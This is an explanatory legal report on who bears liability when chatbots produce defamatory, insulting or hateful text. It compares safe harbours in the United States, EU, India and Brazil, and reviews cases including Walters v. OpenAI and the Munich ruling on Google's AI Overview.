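# Who is legally responsible for what a chatbot says when national speech laws conflict

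## What does the law need to know before it can hold anyone responsible for a chatbot's words?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written prompts with new text. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few other companies offer chatbots in most of the world, and each company uses the same few models for nearly all its users. But speech laws are national. The US Constitution protects vulgar verses about a president, but such verses can be a crime in Turkey, where a court in July 2025 ordered a block on replies from the chatbot Grok that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok, and Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) names the company now defending it in court as SpaceXSI.

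Before a court can hold anyone liable (legally responsible) for a chatbot's reply, it has to decide what kind of wrong the words amount to, who helped produce or spread them, what those people knew, and who read the reply. Judges and legislators made the existing rules for people who write, print, sell and repost. Those rules fit generated speech awkwardly because nobody chose its words. Generated speech is text that a model composes in reply to a prompt, as opposed to text that a person wrote and a service stores or links to.

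### How a chatbot composes a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large mathematical function that engineers fit to enormous quantities of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, given the prompt and the reply so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that developers first train a model to predict plausible text, then train it further, often with examples and ratings from paid workers, to follow instructions and decline some requests.

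A chatbot picks each word partly at random, because software that always took the most likely word would tend to repeat itself. Suppose that after the words "In 2019 the mayor was" a model gives "acquitted" a probability of 70% and "convicted" 30%. Of ten people who send the same prompt, about three will read that the mayor was convicted. The mayor may well try it once and see nothing wrong. This makes the evidence unusual, because a chatbot's libel may exist only in one person's conversation and in the company's logs, while anyone can look up a libel in a newspaper.

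The basic procedure for generating text does not check whether a sentence is true. Engineers call a fluent false statement a hallucination. Henderson and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT said one of them, Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had not, but he had written academic articles about trade secrets, which may be why the model linked him to the offence. Such accusations often came with invented quotations and newspaper articles, so they read just like true ones.

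Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but they still hallucinate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade their models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune for high scores therefore end up with models that guess. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces errors to the initial training, the later tuning and the writing of the reply itself.

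Search results help a chatbot answer accurately, but it can still make false claims. In 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction over Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results. According to Techdirt's *liability* archive, the summary had tied two publishers to scams, and the court found that none of the linked pages made those connections.

### Defamation, insult and hate speech

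Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. For example, *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) recounts how ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. In the United States, a claimant must prove an untrue factual claim that damages reputation, its publication to anyone other than its subject, some fault on the defendant's part, and resulting harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. In England, the claimant must be identifiable and the words must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to reputation, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025). English courts presume the statement is false, so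 the defendant must prove it true.

Insult laws punish offensive expression about a person, an office, a nation or a religion, whether or not it is factually false. A poem that calls a head of state a pig contains no factual claim to check, but it is still an offence in some countries.

Hate speech laws cover attacks on people for their race, religion, ethnicity or a similar trait. A reply that describes a religious minority as vermin and urges readers to drive them out would break such a law in much of Europe, even if it contained no false statement. Many countries also punish the denial of historical crimes, so a reply stating that the Holocaust never happened can be criminal in Germany and France. Prosecutors do not have to prove in each trial that the Holocaust happened.

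More accurate models therefore help with defamation and denial, but hardly at all with insult. Countries also differ in what speech they object to. Developers hire testers to provoke models into hate speech and offensive language, but Henderson and colleagues note that some of the resulting output would not be grounds for legal action in the United States, either because the First Amendment protects it or because it falls outside the limits of tort law (the law of civil wrongs).

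### Who can be a defendant

Nobody can sue or prosecute the model behind a chatbot, because an AI system has no legal personality, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Legal personality is the standing to hold rights and duties, which a company has and a piece of software lacks. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed statutes saying that AI systems lack it, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports. An Ohio bill would go further and place liability on users, and in some circumstances on developers, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. The Law Commission also raised the option of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, but called it potentially radical and doubted that current systems were advanced enough to warrant it.

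An employer usually answers for wrongs that an employee commits at work, but only because the employee is a person who is also liable. No one can answer for an AI system in this way, as Whittaker (2026) explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The claimant therefore has to find a person or company whose own conduct was wrongful, and there are several possibilities.

| Possible defendant | Part in the reply | Likely obstacle for the claimant |
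|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model, and may only license it to others | Distance from the particular sentence |
| Provider | Offers the chatbot to the public and can change how it behaves | No employee saw the reply |
| Business that builds on the model | Puts the model behind its own service, such as a help desk | Little control over how the developer trained the model |
| Platform | Displays the reply to other people | Legal protection for hosts of other people's content |
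| User | Writes the prompt | The question may have been innocent |
| Repeater | Reposts, prints or reads out the reply | May be abroad, anonymous or short of money |

One company can appear in several rows. OpenAI, for example, is both the developer and the provider of ChatGPT. For other products, the Law Commission counts up to seven steps between collecting the data and monitoring the finished system. A different firm may handle each step, and those firms may be in different countries.

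Henderson and colleagues expect the company that runs the chatbot to be the main target of lawsuits. The company will argue that it did nothing, because American copyright courts have held that when software responds automatically to a request, the act is the user's. Henderson and colleagues still think courts are likely to treat designing a system that answers prompts as the company's own act, even though nobody there decides how to answer each prompt. That seems the better view, since the company built the system to answer prompts.

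How much of the blame shifts to the user depends on the prompt. Henderson and colleagues imagine a chatbot reporting, in response to different prompts, that an innocent man named Brian Lee committed a robbery. If the user asked "What can you tell me about Brian Lee?", the chatbot made the false accusation. If the user asked for a story about a robber of that name, the chatbot supplied fiction on request, and the wrong begins only when the user presents the story as fact. A request for "factual support" for the argument that Lee committed a particular robbery falls between these cases, since the user may want fiction or may believe the charge.

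Under English law, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author. A clickbait website called The Enlightened Mindset attributed to Binns a quotation about robots and acting that he did not recall giving, and placed him at the wrong university. Binns and Edwards assume that a language model wrote the text. The website would be liable if the words were defamatory, but it is a poor defendant because it is probably outside the country and may have no assets. A judgment against it would also not stop a chatbot from producing the quotation again. Warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes can count against someone who repeats its words because, as Henderson and colleagues note, an effective warning puts the user on notice that the text may be false.

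### Author, distributor and host

The law has long held people responsible for words according to their part in spreading them. An author or editor decides what the text says and bears the most responsibility. A distributor, such as a bookshop, passes the text on and is typically liable only if it knew or should have known what was in it. A host stores what other people post, and many countries give hosts a safe harbour, which is statutory protection from liability for that content.

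Chatbots don't fit this scheme well. A provider does not decide on each sentence, which makes it look like a distributor, but the text has no other author. An English judge considered a milder version of this problem in 2009, when a training company sued Google over search snippets that put the word "scam" next to its name. The judge held that Google was not a publisher, largely because the process was automatic and no human reviewed the result. Binns and Edwards now consider the precedent questionable, and cite an Australian court that rejected its reasoning on the ground that search engines work exactly as their owners intend. According to Techdirt, the Munich court went further and classed the AI Overview summary as Google's own content.

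English lawyers have recently tried to restate the test. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a legal statement on unintended AI harms. It does not bind any court, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026). A draft distinguished publishers who create a statement from those who merely spread it. In the final version, the test is instead whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to the statement, this is more likely where someone manually reviews the output before publication, or deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

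Even a developer that only licensed its model might count as a publisher if it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication, according to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*. A business is exposed to liability when it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf. Companies that use AI to write also face an uncomfortable choice about human review. Reviewing the text makes a company look more like a publisher, but Whittaker notes that several common defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed.

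### Fault and remedies

How much a claimant must prove about the defendant's state of mind varies widely. English libel requires no intention; Binns and Edwards describe it as strict liability, meaning liability without fault. In the United States, a private person must usually show at least negligence, meaning the defendant should have known the statement was false. A public figure must show actual malice, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Crimes of insult and hate speech commonly require intent.

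A model has no state of mind, so courts must look for one among people and decide what those people have to know. Every provider knows that its chatbot will sometimes make false accusations, but hardly any knows beforehand that it will accuse a particular person, such as Brian Lee. Henderson and colleagues observe that American courts applying the actual malice standard have generally required knowledge of, or wilful blindness to, the particular claim. A letter of complaint can therefore immediately change a provider's legal position, because it tells the provider about the particular claim.

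Criminal law has the same gap. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors with no human check, and the system makes false statances because they sell more investments. The relevant English offence requires knowledge or recklessness. The company did not know of any particular falsehood, and it was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If the prosecutor can prove neither, the company cannot be convicted of the offence, even though investors acted on the false statements.

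The available remedies are also better suited to text that is more stable than a chatbot's output. Damages compensate a victim for harm already done, but Binns and Edwards object that such awards do little to prevent the next libel. An injunction orders the defendant to stop, which is simple enough for a web page. But a model may hold no stored copy of the offending sentence to delete, and a filter on the victim's name can miss a rephrased prompt or block true statements about someone else with the same name. Criminal courts can fine companies and individuals but can imprison only individuals. A government that cannot reach the company may turn to a blocking order, which makes particular content or a whole service unavailable in the country.

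### Private replies and public posts

In defamation law, a statement is published once one person other than its subject receives it. Henderson and colleagues point out that someone who asks a chatbot about themselves and gets a damaging falsehood has therefore not been defamed unless someone else also receives it. Most chatbot replies appear in a private conversation, so the claimant may struggle to show that anybody else saw the words or believed them. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had embezzled money. He lost, and Tedone (2026), in *AI, One Year On*, finds the result hard to dispute on the facts because the journalist, the only recipient, had seen repeated warnings about errors and concluded that the accusation was false before acting on it.

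When a user of the social network X tags Grok in a thread, its reply appears as a public post that other people can read, copy and repost. This gives a claimant a fixed, dated text with an audience, so they need not rely on the provider's logs to prove that anyone saw it. Musk's companies run both Grok and X, so it is harder for them to argue that somebody else chose to make the reply public than it would be if a user had posted a screenshot. Whether a statement is public can also determine whether it is a crime. German law punishes Holocaust denial only in public or at a meeting, so the same sentence could be an offence in a post on X but not in a private chat.

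## Do the laws that protect internet platforms also protect chatbots?

These laws probably don't protect a chatbot's provider when the chatbot has composed the words itself. The main safe harbours, in the United States, the European Union, India and Brazil, all shield a service from liability for information that came from somebody else, and nobody else supplied an accusation that a chatbot made up. The answer is less clear when the chatbot quotes a web page, summarises one or rewrites a user's own text. A provider without a safe harbour is not automatically liable, because the claimant still has to prove defamation or whatever other wrong is at issue.

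### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta remains immune even if it receives a complaint and leaves the post up, which makes Section 230 far more generous than the other safe harbours.

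*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) protects a platform from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider", and chatbot cases depend on the word "another". The act defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. One post can therefore have two such providers, and a company that is one of them has no immunity for that post.

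Courts interpret "development" narrowly, because a literal reading could cover almost anything a website does, including supplying the box that users type in. Under the material contribution test, a service loses protection only if it contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) illustrates this with a case against Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, denied immunity for profiles that the site built from compulsory answers to discriminatory questions. The site kept its immunity for an open "Additional Comments" box, because it had not told users what to write there or encouraged anything illegal.

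### A quotation, a summary and an invention

Suppose a local newspaper wrongly reports on its website that a mayor took a bribe. A chatbot with web search might quote the newspaper's sentence, paraphrase it, or add that the mayor went to prison, a claim that appears on no web page.

A chatbot has the best claim to protection when it quotes someone else's words. Henderson and colleagues pointed in 2023 to a line of cases about search engines, including *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a federal appeals court held Google immune for the snippets of text under its search results because the words came from other people's pages. A chatbot that could only quote would be in much the same position. But even an exact quotation can mislead. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with text from the "Do Not Do This" part of a medical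 page. They thought courts would be less inclined to grant immunity in that case, because the system had reversed the meaning of the third party's words. The same would presumably apply if a chatbot answered a question about an innocent man by quoting a true report about a convicted man with the same name.

A faithful summary of a false newspaper story is a harder case. The chatbot's provider has a decent argument under the material contribution test, since the newspaper made the false charge and the chatbot changed only the wording. The statute also lists tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among the software it covers, so Congress evidently expected protected services to do some processing. But a company can run a covered service and still be partly responsible for creating a particular text. Villanueva points to a case against a company called The Source for Public Data,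 in which another federal appeals court let claims go ahead because the company's own processing of public records had allegedly introduced the errors. The provider therefore has a stronger defense when a summary repeats the newspaper's mistake than when it adds one. Henderson and colleagues expected that courts would find it complicated to work out how much of such a text came from the sources and how much from the model.

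The claim that the mayor went to prison is the easiest case, and the provider would probably lose. If no document ever said that the mayor went to prison, no third party provided that information. A lawyer could still argue that everything a model writes derives from other people's text, and models do sometimes reproduce their training data closely. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated poetry or polemics would go beyond selecting and digesting content, and so fall outside the protection, though remarks at a hearing are not binding. Reason, an American magazine, reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it would not protect the company behind a chatbot.

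Henderson and colleagues noticed that a rule meant to encourage moderation could reward companies that do less of it. Companies make models safer partly by paying contractors to write good example answers, but the more a company does this, the more it resembles an author. Using ratings volunteered by users would make the company look more like a platform, but it would also let hostile users train the model to behave badly.

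### What American courts and legislators have done since 2023

No American court has set a general rule for chatbots. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* notes that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generated output, and Villanueva, writing in April 2026, found no clear rule for a platform whose own bot checks users' posts. The most useful ruling so far concerns advertisements.

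In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had lost money to fraudsters who advertised on Facebook and Instagram to push up the price of a Chinese stock. According to the complaint, the fraudsters used a Meta tool that generates additional text and images around an advertiser's message. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the false promises without the fraudsters' prompting, but held that the "language is still the creation of Meta".

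On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about the same type of fraud on the same platform, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudsters' advertisements. Together, the rulings gave Meta immunity for distributing someone else's words but not, at that stage, for writing new ones. Even the rule on distribution is unsettled. Binns and Edwards note that in 2024 a different appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own expression.

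*Bouck* is limited authority because it is a trial court's decision and the judge had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. The investors also lost in June 2026. Their argument that Meta helped write the false statements had turned the case into one about misstatements in the sale of securities, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. That statute would not bar a defamation claim.

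The timing of immunity matters almost as much as its scope, because much of its value to a company comes from ending a lawsuit before the expensive stages. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts in recent generative AI cases are becoming more reluctant to apply the protection on an early motion to dismiss. The Ninth Circuit then held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms...*, criticises the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Even a good Section 230 argument may therefore not protect a chatbot provider until after a trial.

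Some providers have not tried to use Section 230 as a defence. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, raised several other defences in one lawsuit, and a commentator told Fortune (2025) that leaving out Section 230 was a kind of recognition that it was probably invalid as a defence. That may be so, although defendants also leave out arguments for tactical reasons. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the protection but did not become law. Henderson and colleagues remark that the bill could be read either way on whether Section 230 already covers generative AI, since there would be little need for an exclusion if it clearly did not.

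### Is the user the source?

A provider's best argument for a safe harbour is that the information came from the user, since a chatbot writes nothing until someone types a prompt and then responds automatically. American courts have long protected neutral tools that organise or match what users supply, and Fortune (2025) sets out the argument for giving the same protection to a chatbot that processes users' input neutrally. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the American law firm Crowell, bases its case for immunity partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a recommendation algorithm as a passive pipe. That comparison is loose because the posts in *Taamneh* came from Islamic State supporters, and the Court decided whether Twitter had assisted terrorism, not whether Section 230 applied.

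The argument is strong for some prompts. If a user pastes in a letter accusing the mayor of bribery and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, the accusation is plainly the user's. The same is true if the user asks for a translation and gets an accurate one. Henderson and colleagues made a similar point about users who give the model examples to imitate, arguing that the more the reply reuses what the user supplied, the more the provider resembles a platform.

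It is much weaker for an open question, such as the one about Brian Lee, because the prompt contains no accusation for the chatbot to process. Binns and Edwards quote Hacker and colleagues, who wrote about European law that people who request information from a model can hardly be said to provide it. In the Fortune article, Walke makes a similar point about Section 230, that the code that determines what the user reads belongs to the platform and not to a third party.

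A user who supplies a rough claim and asks the chatbot to make it persuasive falls between these cases. Suppose the prompt is "Write a post saying the mayor takes bribes", and the reply adds a date, a sum and the name of a builder who paid. The user is responsible for the general charge, but the chatbot supplied the details that make it believable. The court in *Bouck* ruled against Meta on much the same facts. Proving that the user was also to blame is not enough to protect the provider under Section 230, because a provider loses immunity if it is responsible even "in part" for the content. The sensible approach is to ask who supplied the unlawful element of each statement. The provider would then be protected for the spelling correction but responsible for the invented builder.

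### Article 6 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries in all member states. Under Article 6, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 DSA*, a service that stores "information provided by a recipient of the service" is not liable for it if the service does not actually know that the content is illegal and, where someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it does know, it must quickly remove the content or block access to it to remain protected. A platform that ignores a clear and well-founded complaint therefore loses its protection in the EU but would keep it in the United States.

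A "recipient of the service" is a user, so Article 6 readily covers a prompt that a chatbot stores in someone's account. The reply is different because recital 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) denies the exemption for information that comes from the service itself, such as material produced under its own "editorial responsibility". Editorial responsibility is only an example, and the exclusion covers the provider's own information generally, so it can apply even if nobody edits the chatbot's output. Automation doesn't help the company either, because recital 18 refers to automatic processing of information that the user provided.

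Binns and Edwards report a scholarly consensus that chatbots should not benefit from platform defences. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) conclude more cautiously in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* that rules designed for user-generated content do not obviously extend to chatbots. Some cases remain arguable, such as when a user publishes a conversation through a public link. The user has asked the company to store the conversation, but the company's model wrote part of it.

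The conditions also work badly for generated speech. Under Recital 22, a host does not have the required knowledge merely because it knows in general that people store illegal content on its service, but a precise notice about one item can supply that knowledge. A chatbot company could respond to such a notice by deleting the saved conversation, but this would not change the model.

Even when a service meets every condition, Article 6(4) leaves national courts and authorities free to order it to end or prevent an infringement. Article 6 can therefore protect a platform from having to pay damages or being convicted, but not from being ordered to take something down. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the Munich court that ruled against Google's AI Overview in May 2026 relied partly on Article 6(4) in refusing to let the DSA displace German law.

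On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to receive such a designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The designation imposes duties on OpenAI but does not give it the same protection as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers, all of which apply from January 2027. They add that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users there, and that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it often answers without searching the web. Whether OpenAI is exempt from liability for a given sentence still depends on who provided that sentence.

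### Russmedia and the data protection route

A claimant in Europe may be able to avoid the safe harbour by suing under data protection law. In August 2018 someone posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number, on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but by then other websites had copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host.

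The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, disagreed with that approach on 2 December 2025. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) treats Russmedia as a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. A controller helps decide why and how someone's data is used, and has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Russmedia therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. If neither was true, it had to refuse the advertisement unless another exception applied. It also had to take measures against copying. The hosting exemption could not relieve it of these duties, so removing the advertisement promptly was no defence.

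*Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains that the judgment may apply beyond marketplaces because the court relied on terms of use that let Russmedia copy, modify and distribute advertisements for its own purposes, and many online services have similar terms. Woods also stresses the judgment's limits. The case involved sensitive data, which the law protects more strictly, and the court interpreted an older directive that is not worded exactly like the DSA. The exemption still applies to other claims about unlawful content. British courts may take account of the judgment but do not have to follow it.

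The court did not consider chatbots, but a company that designs and runs a system that composes claims about people seems at least as involved in the use of their data as a marketplace that receives a finished advertisement. Woods notes that a claim about someone's sex life counts as sensitive data whether it is true or false, so an affair invented by a chatbot could qualify. It is less clear what checking before publication would require of a chatbot, which has no advertiser to identify and composes its text only when someone asks. The GDPR protects only living people, so it does not help a company that a chatbot calls a fraud or a government that objects to insults against the nation.

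### India's Section 79

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects an intermediary from liability for third-party information that it makes available or hosts. The Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to that record. To keep the protection, a service must follow the government's due diligence rules. A service that does more than give access to a system carrying other people's information must also not start the transmission, select its receiver, or select or modify its contents. Any service loses the protection if it fails to remove unlawful material promptly after a court order or a government notification.

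Section 79 seems to fit generated speech no better than Article 6 does. A chatbot provider could argue that the user starts the exchange and receives the reply, but the software selects every word of that reply, which is hard to describe as third-party information. No Indian court appears to have settled whether Section 79 applies.

The government has still used the safe harbour as a threat. On 2 January 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology wrote to X about sexualised images that users were making with Grok. It gave X 72 hours to report what it had done and warned that X could lose its Section 79 protection if it failed to comply. The same legal threat would work for text. The threat is slightly odd, because if Grok's output is X's own, X never had a safe harbour for it. But X has far more to lose if it becomes liable for the millions of posts its users write, so threatening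 to remove that protection can put pressure on X over Grok.

### Brazil's Article 19

Brazil used to have one of the more protective rules outside the United States. *From Shield to Scrutiny* (Massaro and Reis, 2025) explains that Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 law on internet rights, made a service liable for what its users posted only if it disobeyed a specific court order, with exceptions such as intimate images. *Court* (Richter, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional on 26 June 2025, by eight votes to three. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in a Stanford database, instead dates the new interpretation to 17 June 2026, possibly because of a later decision in the same cases. It notes that the statute's wording has not changed.

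The court replaced the single rule with several, which vary with the type of content and how involved the service was, as Baker McKenzie's *Brazil* sets out. For many unlawful posts, a victim's complaint is now enough to create a duty to act. A service can also be liable for systemic failures to deal with certain kinds of content, though Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court Modifies the Internet Civil Framework and Expands Platform Liability* notes that one isolated illegal item does not prove such a failure.

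However, much of the old rule still applies to defamation and insult. Machado Meyer's *Brazilian Supreme Court changes platform liability regime* reports that Article 19 still covers crimes against honour, which include both offences in Brazil, although a service may remove a post after a private complaint. Once a court has found a statement offensive, other social networks must remove identical copies when notified. This requirement does not help when a chatbot varies its wording.

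The ruling also presumes that services are liable, even without a complaint, for illegal content in paid advertisements and in "artificial distribution networks (chatbots or robots)". The quoted phrase most naturally describes groups of automated accounts that spread a message, not an assistant that answers questions under its own name, though a judge could read it more broadly. It is also unclear how the presumption fits with the special rule for honour crimes, since a network of bots can spread libel as well as fraud. In any case, Article 19 deals with content from third parties, so a company whose chatbot invents an accusation has little basis for insisting on a court order first.

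### When a platform hosts its own bot

Suppose Ana posts on X that a councillor takes bribes. Ben tags Grok and asks whether this is true, and Grok falsely answers that a court convicted the councillor in 2021. Carla then posts a screenshot of the answer on X and Facebook.

Villanueva argues that American courts should examine each piece of information separately. X is immune for Ana's accusation and Ben's question. It could defend Grok's answer as the output of a neutral tool if Grok had only repeated the question or pointed to news reports, but Grok added a conviction that neither Ana nor Ben had mentioned. Meta is immune for Carla's screenshot on Facebook. X has a weaker claim to immunity for the same screenshot, because Section 230 covers only information from another provider, and X's own product generated the words that Carla copied.

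X would have a better defence if an unrelated company ran Grok. Henderson and colleagues thought a website that only hosts other firms' models would probably be immune, even if the firms that made the models were not.

European law leads to a similar division. X hosts Ana's post, so it can keep its exemption by removing the post once it knows the post is illegal. Even if Grok's account counts as a user, X has no exemption for its posts, because Article 6(2) withdraws the exemption where a user acts "under the authority or the control of the provider", as Grok's account plainly does.

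The bot may also weaken X's protection for the original post. If Grok had read Ana's accusation and correctly told Ben that it was false, the councillor might argue that X then knew about it. In *Bouck*, Meta said that only software had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements, but the judge would not let it plead ignorance on that ground. Eric Goldman's blog criticises the judge for passing too quickly over the question of when a machine's analysis counts as a company's knowledge. In Europe, recital 22 states that a host can gain knowledge through its own investigations, but not merely by indexing or recommending posts automatically. A fact-checking reply seems to fall between the two.

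A regulator could also act without deciding who authored a chatbot's statements. Villanueva suggests that American consumer protection law may suit these cases better, because the Federal Trade Commission could ask whether X misled people by presenting Grok as a reliable way to check a claim. Such a case would concern the product's design, and Section 230 would be less of an obstacle.

| Safe harbour | Information it covers | How a service keeps protection | Likely position of an accusation the chatbot invented |
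|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Section 230 | Information from another content provider | No duty to remove after a complaint, but it must not materially contribute to what makes the content unlawful | Probably unprotected; no general ruling on chatbots yet |
| European Union, DSA Article 6 | Information from a user, stored at the user's request | No knowledge of illegality, or quick removal once it knows; injunctions remain possible | Probably unprotected; GDPR duties apply separately |
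| India, Section 79 | Third-party information | Due diligence, no selecting or modifying of content, and removal after an official order | Probably unprotected; apparently untested in court |
| Brazil, Article 19 | Content from third parties | For crimes against honour, compliance with a court order; for much other content, action after a complaint | Probably unprotected; the reference to chatbots seems aimed at bot networks |

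## Can a company be sued for defamation in the United States over its chatbot's answers?

Yes, and people have sued OpenAI, Google and Meta over chatbot answers, but winning is hard. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in October 2025 that no American court had awarded damages in such a case. Mark Walters had lost his case against OpenAI that May. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his lawsuit against Google. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, appears to have a stronger claim than either man because it says customers cancelled contracts after reading a false summary. The judges in the Walters and Starbuck cases applied ordinary defamation law and did not base their rulings on Section 230.

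### What the claimant has to prove

The claimant must show that the chatbot made a false statement of fact. Courts ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the words in context, so an obvious joke is not defamatory even if it is literally untrue. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI suggested that its chatbot's output can never really count as fact because it is "probabilistic". That seems too broad, because someone who asks what a lawsuit is about wants facts, gets an answer phrased as fact, and cannot tell from the wording how the software chose it.

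A statement needs to reach only one person other than the claimant to count as published. In the Walters case, OpenAI argued that there had been no publication because its terms describe ChatGPT as a tool for drafting text that the user then owns. This argument is stronger when the user wants help with a letter than when the user wants information. A claimant who typed the prompts also needs evidence that someone else read the answers.

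Fault is even harder to prove. A public figure must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than is usual in civil cases. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, these would be the reporter and the editor. Nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's reply before the user does, so the claimant must instead show actual malice by the people who built the system, or by those who received complaints and did nothing.

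The claimant must also prove harm, such as lost business, a damaged reputation or distress. Many states presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but if the statement concerns a public controversy, the First Amendment allows presumed damages only if the claimant proves actual malice. Actual losses are hard to trace to a private conversation. For example, a job applicant who never gets an interview is unlikely to find out that the employer asked a chatbot about them.

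### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state, accusing his office of violating the group's rights during an investigation. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun news website and sat on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint that began the lawsuit. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what happened next, using chat logs and sworn testimony. This is OpenAI's account, though the judge accepted its main points.

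Riehl first pasted passages from the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation, pasted a link to the document and asked ChatGPT to "summarize the different accusations or complaint against the defendant". ChatGPT replied that it could not open web pages, which was true of the version he was using. When Riehl pasted the link again, ChatGPT produced a summary anyway, in which an unnamed treasurer of the foundation was accused of embezzlement. Riehl asked once more, and the reply named the defendant as Mark Walters. He then asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT made one up.

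Walters was a radio host and had been Riehl's friend for more than ten years. Riehl knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer and that the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl searched the web for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number in the reply belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. The head of the foundation then told him that the story was made up. Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters both entered the same prompts, but ChatGPT did not repeat it.

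Walters sued in June 2023. In January 2024, Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case continue without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because no important fact was in dispute. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her reasons on meaning, fault and harm, each of which was enough to defeat the claim.

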